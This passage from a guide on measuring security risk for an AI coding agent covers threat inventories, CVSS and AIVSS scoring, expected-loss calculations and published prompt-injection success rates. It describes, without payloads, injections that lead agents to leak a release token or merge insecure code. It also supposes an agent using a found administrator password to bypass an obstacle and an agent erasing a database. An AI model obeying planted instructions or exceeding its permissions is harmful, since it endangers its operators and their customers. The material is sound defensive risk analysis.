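The team needs a rule for what counts as new, or it could keep adding variations indefinitely. Aviv and colleagues had the same problem with deployments of the payments protocol, and counted a deployment as a new type only if it exposed a threat that the existing types did not. The team could similarly add an entry to the inventory only if the controls already planned for existing entries wouldn't deal with it. Rewording the malicious issue wouldn't justify a new entry, but attaching a malicious file to it might, if the agent opens attachments in a program with its own flaws.

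The team can stop when it has been through every arrow, asset and routine job, and further incidents no longer add entries. Suppose it reads 40 relevant incidents, picked at random from the library, and none adds an entry. If 7.2% of the library's relevant incidents would have added one, the chance of this happening would be about 0.928^40, or 5%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below about 7%.

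That figure applies only to incidents in the library, and it is informative only if the team kept its entries specific. An inventory with the single entry "the agent does something harmful" would pass the test because every incident fits that entry.

### What forces a revision

A new tool is the clearest reason to reopen the inventory, because it can bring in new actors. If the agent gets a web browser, anyone who publishes a web page can reach it, and the team should return to the techniques it set aside because the agent had no browser. A new permission can make an existing entry more serious without adding any actor. For example, if the agent may merge its own changes, it can merge insecure code that results from a planted note without anyone's approval.

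A change in instructions can matter as much as a change in permissions. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user wants a camera for at most $50, and a helper agent must flag any proposed payment above that limit. An update that changes only the helper's prompt lets it accept exceptions that seem justified. The merchant then supplies a justification, and the user approves a limit of $80. A team that reviewed only code changes would have missed this update.

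The effect of changing the model is harder to predict. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran their 350 attacks on the open-source agent DB-GPT with four models. When GPT-5.2 replaced DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate of planted code fell from 68% to 16%, while that of planted database queries rose from 24% to 48%. With 25 attacks per technique, the increase could be due to chance, but the decrease probably isn't.

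They conclude that a different model shifts the risk rather than removing it, which is true but understates how much the choice of model mattered. Across all fourteen techniques, 36% of the attacks succeeded with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 17% to 18% with each of the other three models. A company could therefore gain a lot by switching models, as long as it repeats its tests afterwards rather than assuming that every entry has improved.

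The appointment company should revise its inventory when a new incident involves a hazard that the company also has. After reading about the breach of Hugging Face, it might search its repository for passwords and find an administrator's password in an old script. It would then add a ninth entry, in which the agent meets an obstacle in a task and uses the password to get around it.

The easiest way to catch internal changes is to keep the inventory in the same repository as the agent's configuration and require a review of both whenever someone changes the tools, permissions, instructions or model. Suppliers' updates and new incidents don't pass through that repository, so the team also needs to check for them on a regular schedule.

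### Why nobody can prove that an inventory is complete

Aviv and colleagues' comparison doesn't prove that their catalogue is complete. An apparently independent method produced 124 scenarios and added nothing to the catalogue, but both analyses used the same description of the protocol, so anything missing from the description could be missing from both. The appointment company would have the same problem if three analysts worked from a drawing that left out the release token, because they could agree perfectly and all miss the worst entry.

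Tests can't close the gap, because the agent may respond differently to the same text on another day. Libraries of published incidents can't close it either.

The company can honestly claim only that, on a certain date and with the listed tools, permissions and model, it used named methods to consider every arrow in the drawing and found these eight entries. A customer or auditor could check that claim. After an incident, the company could use it to find out whether the drawing had lacked a component or the team had asked the wrong question about a component it already knew.

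## Turning an entry into a measured risk

The appointment company has eight entries and probably can't fix them all this month. Asking which has the highest risk doesn't settle the order, because people use "risk" for three different quantities:

- Severity: how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it.
- Success probability: how often an attempt, or a routine job, ends in harm.
- Expected loss: the average harm over a period, usually in money per year.

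Severity and risk can rank the same entries differently. The leaked token is more severe than the costly query, but a query that blocks bookings every week could cost the company more than a token that nobody tries to steal.

### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a base score. In version 4.0, five questions concern how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs an account. The other six concern its impact. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, they rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for systems beyond it. The ratings for systems beyond it matter for the coding agent, because a stolen release token would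 do most of its damage at the clinics. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high.

The CVSS formula represents expert judgement rather than how often attacks happen. When NIST (2022) evaluated the version 3 formula, it tested how well the scores matched the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The NVD publishes only base scores, which leave out current threats and the circumstances of any particular organisation. If a vendor announces a flaw without details, the NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10.0, so a 10.0 can mean either that a flaw is extremely severe or that outsiders know almost nothing about it.

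CVSS is also designed around an attacker, so it is a poor fit for the erased database, which was an accident. An analyst could force the incident to fit the CVSS questions, but "what privileges does the attacker need?" has no sensible answer when a developer has asked the agent to run the tests.

### What AIVSS adds for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the release of version 0.8 to 19 March, and Spektion, a security vendor, still gave that as the version in mid-2026. The formula has two steps:

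uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, access to tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and the ability to change its own configuration. T is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. M is 1.00 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

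In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct impact is low. The ten factors add up to an F of 6.5, T is 0.97 and M is 1.00. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which gives a total of 7.1, or "high". When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent before patching the flaw. Removing the assistant's lasting memory and its ability to modify itself would lower F to 4.5 and the score to 5.5.

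OWASP warns that AIVSS scores rank risks but don't measure the distance between them, so nobody should average them, and a team should treat two scores in the same band as equal. A score of 7.1 isn't twice as bad as 3.55, and it doesn't mean a 71% chance of harm. Yet the formula itself adds and multiplies such numbers, which leads to strange results. With the factors from the example, a flaw with a CVSS score of zero would still get an AIVSS score of 6.3. Even the best mitigation can reduce a score by only a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional and has yet to calibrate.

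AIVSS also compresses the scale. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of those AIVSS scores are critical. A company that scored its inventory this way could easily find nearly every entry rated urgent.

### A simple model of expected loss

Expected loss uses quantities that somebody can in principle count:

expected yearly loss = exposures per year × chance of harm per exposure × loss per event

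An exposure is an occasion when the harm could happen, such as a session in which the agent might run the wrong tests. The inputs are multiplied together, unlike the components of Guru and colleagues' actor score. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating and regulating AI risk, likewise defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. It adds that a model's risk varies with where it is deployed, because the same behaviour can do more harm in some settings than in others.

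Insurers need these inputs to set a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, uses the same calculation, with the inputs named severity, probability and usage. A company would have to get each input from a different source.

A company can count exposures using its own system logs, which record how many issues the agent read and how often it ran tests. It can estimate the chance of harm from attack tests or replications, ideally on a copy of its own system, and the loss per event from records of past losses, such as the cost of restoring a database or notifying patients. Attack tests can also help estimate the loss, because they show the most sensitive data an agent will give up, and so how bad the worst case could be.

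Incident libraries don't supply any of the rates, because they don't count the sessions in which nothing happened. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) develops a way to price insurance from records of agents' actions. It uses public records of cyber losses and outages to set a scale for severity, but doesn't treat them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

Without good inputs, a risk estimate can span a very wide range. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates the yearly liability for copyright violations on an example AI platform. It multiplies about 3 million queries a year by three small fractions, for prevalence, model failure and legal enforcement, and then by a typical loss of about 30,000 per violation, which gives 10,000 a year. But the paper puts the loss per violation anywhere from about 300 to 3 million, so the same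 calculation could give anywhere from 100 to 1 million. The paper presents the example to illustrate the structure of the calculation, not as an estimate to use.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

The best public evidence on the chance of harm comes from competitions and benchmarks. Their headline rates differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later competition, with 464 participants and 13 models, that covered coding agents, tool use and computer use. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with the attacker revising the text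 after each failure.

| Test | What counts as one trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | An attempt | About 3.4% |
| 2025 competition, a subset of attacks | A prohibited behaviour, with one query | 20–60%, depending on the model |
| The same subset | A prohibited behaviour, with ten queries | Nearly 100% for most models |
| He and Zharmagambetov | An attempt | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
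| *BrowseSafe++* | A task, with the original injection | 0.5–4% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | A task, with up to 64 adaptive attempts | 31–95% |

A company that tested its agent only with a list of known injections would see odds like those in the fifth row, but a patient attacker would have the odds in the sixth. A fixed test can also rank models incorrectly. The original injections worked on 2.05% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.59% against Kimi K2, so Kimi K2 looked safer. After adaptation, the rates were 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% for Kimi K2.

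Calculating the effect of repetition instead of measuring it can give badly wrong results. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeded would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 64 attempts at the original rates, this formula gives 73% for Sonnet 5, which is far too high, and 32% for Kimi K2, which is far too low. The attacker probably learned from each failure against Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 presumably resisted injection on some tasks however the attacker worded it, so further attempts on those tasks added little.

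The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. When the agent had to change something, rather than give a wrong answer, the adaptive rate fell to 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5, but stayed between 59% and 91% for the other five models. A success rate doesn't show how much damage an attack does, and a leaked token has different consequences from a wrong answer. So in their tests of data agents, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the extent of the damage separately from how often attacks worked.

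Before using a published rate, a team should check how many attempts the attacker was allowed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines a comparison in which one method asked for a single answer per request, while another could make five searches of up to five rewordings each. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) deals with this by stating the number of adaptive attempts when it reports the share of scenarios that resist them. Its tests of Gemini models ran without Google's safety classifiers or the injection defences Google uses outside the model. Rates measured this way apply to the model alone and probably overstate the danger of the finished product.

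Defences can also make attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90 and the average number of queries from 109 to 227. That might discourage someone who attacks thousands of sites for small gains, but $35 is unlikely to deter an attacker who wants a token that reaches every clinic. In 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded on one set of tests, the agent also finished the user's task, so a developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would have missed the attack.

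### Two entries worked through

All the company's numbers below are invented, and only the method should carry over to a real system.

For the leaked token, the team counts each determined attacker as one exposure, rather than each hostile issue, because the agent's comments are public and an attacker can see how it responded and try again, as in the adaptive tests. The team assumes between one such attacker in ten years and two a year. Guided by the *BrowseSafe++* rates for goals that require a change, it puts the chance of a leak at 5% to 50% per attacker. Those rates come from agents that browsed the web and had no release token, so the team should replace this range with one measured by attacking a copy of its own agent that holds a worthless token.

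For the erased database, suppose that only the tests for the database code clear the tables and that, according to the logs, the agent works on that code in 30 to 50 sessions a year. The team copies the system, connects it to a disposable database and runs 15 such sessions, none of which erases anything.

This is much less reassuring than it sounds. The 95% Wilson upper bound is a standard limit on how high the true rate could plausibly be. With no harm in n sessions, it is

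3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84).

For 15 sessions this gives about 20%, and for 30 sessions about 11%. Wang and colleagues give the same limits for replications that produced no harm. The 15-session limit is that high because an agent that erased the records in 20% of sessions would still get through 15 in a row without an accident about 3.5% of the time (0.8^15), which is unlikely but possible. At 20%, 40 sessions a year would mean eight erasures.

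The team uses 20% as the top of its range and guesses 0.5% for the bottom.

| Illustrative input or result | Leaked token | Erased database |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per year | 0.1–2 determined attackers | 30–50 sessions |
| Chance of harm per exposure | 5–50% | 0.5–20% |
| Loss per event | $50,000–$2 million | $5,000–$200,000 |
| Yearly loss with every input at its lowest | $250 | $750 |
| Yearly loss with every input at its highest | $2 million | $2 million |
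| Average yearly loss | About $80,000 | About $140,000 |
| Average if at most one event a year counts | About $65,000 | About $40,000 |

The two extremes aren't very informative, since all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. The averages are calculated assuming that each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the possible values are spread evenly around the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and that the inputs vary independently. The averages are well above the middle of the range between the two extremes because a few combinations of inputs are very expensive.

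The last two rows rank the entries in opposite orders. The simple formula allows for ten erasures a year, but a company would surely change the setting after the first. If we count only one event a year, the token becomes the more expensive problem. The inputs are too rough for either ranking to be reliable.

The calculation is more useful for showing which unknown to investigate. The loss from an erased database is so uncertain mainly because nobody has checked whether the backup works. If the team restores yesterday's appointments from it and concludes that an erasure would cost at most $20,000, the last figure in the table drops from about $40,000 to about $7,000.

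More test sessions would also help, but slowly. The team would need about 1,500 sessions without an accident to show that the agent, at 40 sessions a year, would erase the database at most once in ten years, which means an upper bound of 0.25% on the risk per session. This may be affordable, since Wang and colleagues report that auditing a model with their whole set of replications cost $0.54 to $47. But setting up a separate test database would take less effort than measuring the hazard, and would remove it.

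### Models with more than three inputs

Researchers have started to build more detailed models, mostly of attackers who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk in each scenario without AI. It then uses benchmark results, as indicators of what current AI models can do, to estimate how much AI raises each factor, including the number of attacks and their chance of success. It combines the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. Drawing values from the network many times gives a range for the total risk and shows which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. Such a model could help the appointment company estimate the number of determined attackers, which it can't predict from its own logs.

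Many of the inputs are expert opinions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the link between a model's capabilities and the resulting risk is too complex to calculate directly, so it asks experts, as the nuclear industry does. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval, using a procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. The experts can still share a bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. For example, experts who had just read about Replit might overestimate the chance of an agent erasing a database.

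The same paper recommends Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief and update it with test results. Suppose the team starts by treating every erasure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 15 sessions without an accident, its best estimate of the rate is 1 in 17, or about 6%, and the chance that the next 40 sessions all go well is 16/56, or about 29%. A team that initially believed erasures were rare would get a far lower estimate from the same tests. With this little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior belief, so the team should record that belief next to the result.

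*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) combines the steps of an agent's failure into an estimate of the risk that remains after controls. Its central theorem covers one failure path at a time and doesn't yet extend to several agents whose controls overlap. The company has a small version of this problem because some of its entries share a remedy.

### When many agents share one model

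Expected loss doesn't show whether harm comes in many small events or one large one. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If their failures are independent, about ten lose money, and the total of about $1 million almost never exceeds $2 million. Now suppose they all use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that an update makes it follow a certain kind of injection at every company. The expected total is still $1 million, but there is a 1% chance of losing $100 million at once.

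*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that ordinary insurance does not work when many customers share a model, because insurers rely on losses being independent and a failure of that model gives every customer a claim at the same time. Customers would probably not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Results from He and Zharmagambetov's competition suggest that even a mixture of models offers limited protection, because some attack strategies worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and across several model families.

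This affects a single inventory as well. The leaked token and the planted note both depend on whether the company's model follows instructions in an issue. The team can add the two expected losses, but multiplying the two probabilities would give the wrong chance of both happening in one year, because a model vulnerable to one attack is probably vulnerable to the other. Statistical tools called copulas can represent such connections, but someone still has to estimate how strong they are.

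### Numbers or coarse bands

Numbers are useful mainly because they expose assumptions. A colleague who reads "two determined attackers a year" instead of "high risk" has a specific claim to disagree with. Numbers also make it possible to compare a loss with the cost of preventing it, and they led the appointment company to test its backup.

The case against such estimates is that people forget how weak the inputs were. Once "$65,000" is in a budget, few readers will remember that one input was a guess about the number of attackers. Some scales also claim more precision than any test could support. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes one with likelihood levels down to one in a trillion. Showing by testing alone that a rate was that low would take nearly four trillion sessions without harm.

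Coarse bands avoid some of this false precision and are quicker to use. But a small change near a boundary can look important, two people may mean quite different things by "likely", and "medium" ratings can't be added together. OWASP is also working with partners on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for agents, in which a short series of questions leads to a decision about what to fix rather than to a score.

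A reasonable compromise is to use numerical bands, such as "about once a year" or "less than once in ten years", and to let an entry cover several bands when the evidence is weak. By the team's inputs, a token could leak anywhere from once a year to once in 200 years, and writing down only the middle would hide how uncertain that estimate is. Entries with good logs and repeated tests can have narrower ranges. The company should also flag any entry whose worst case would put it out of business, whatever its expected loss, because a long-run average is little use to a company that might not survive the first bad year.
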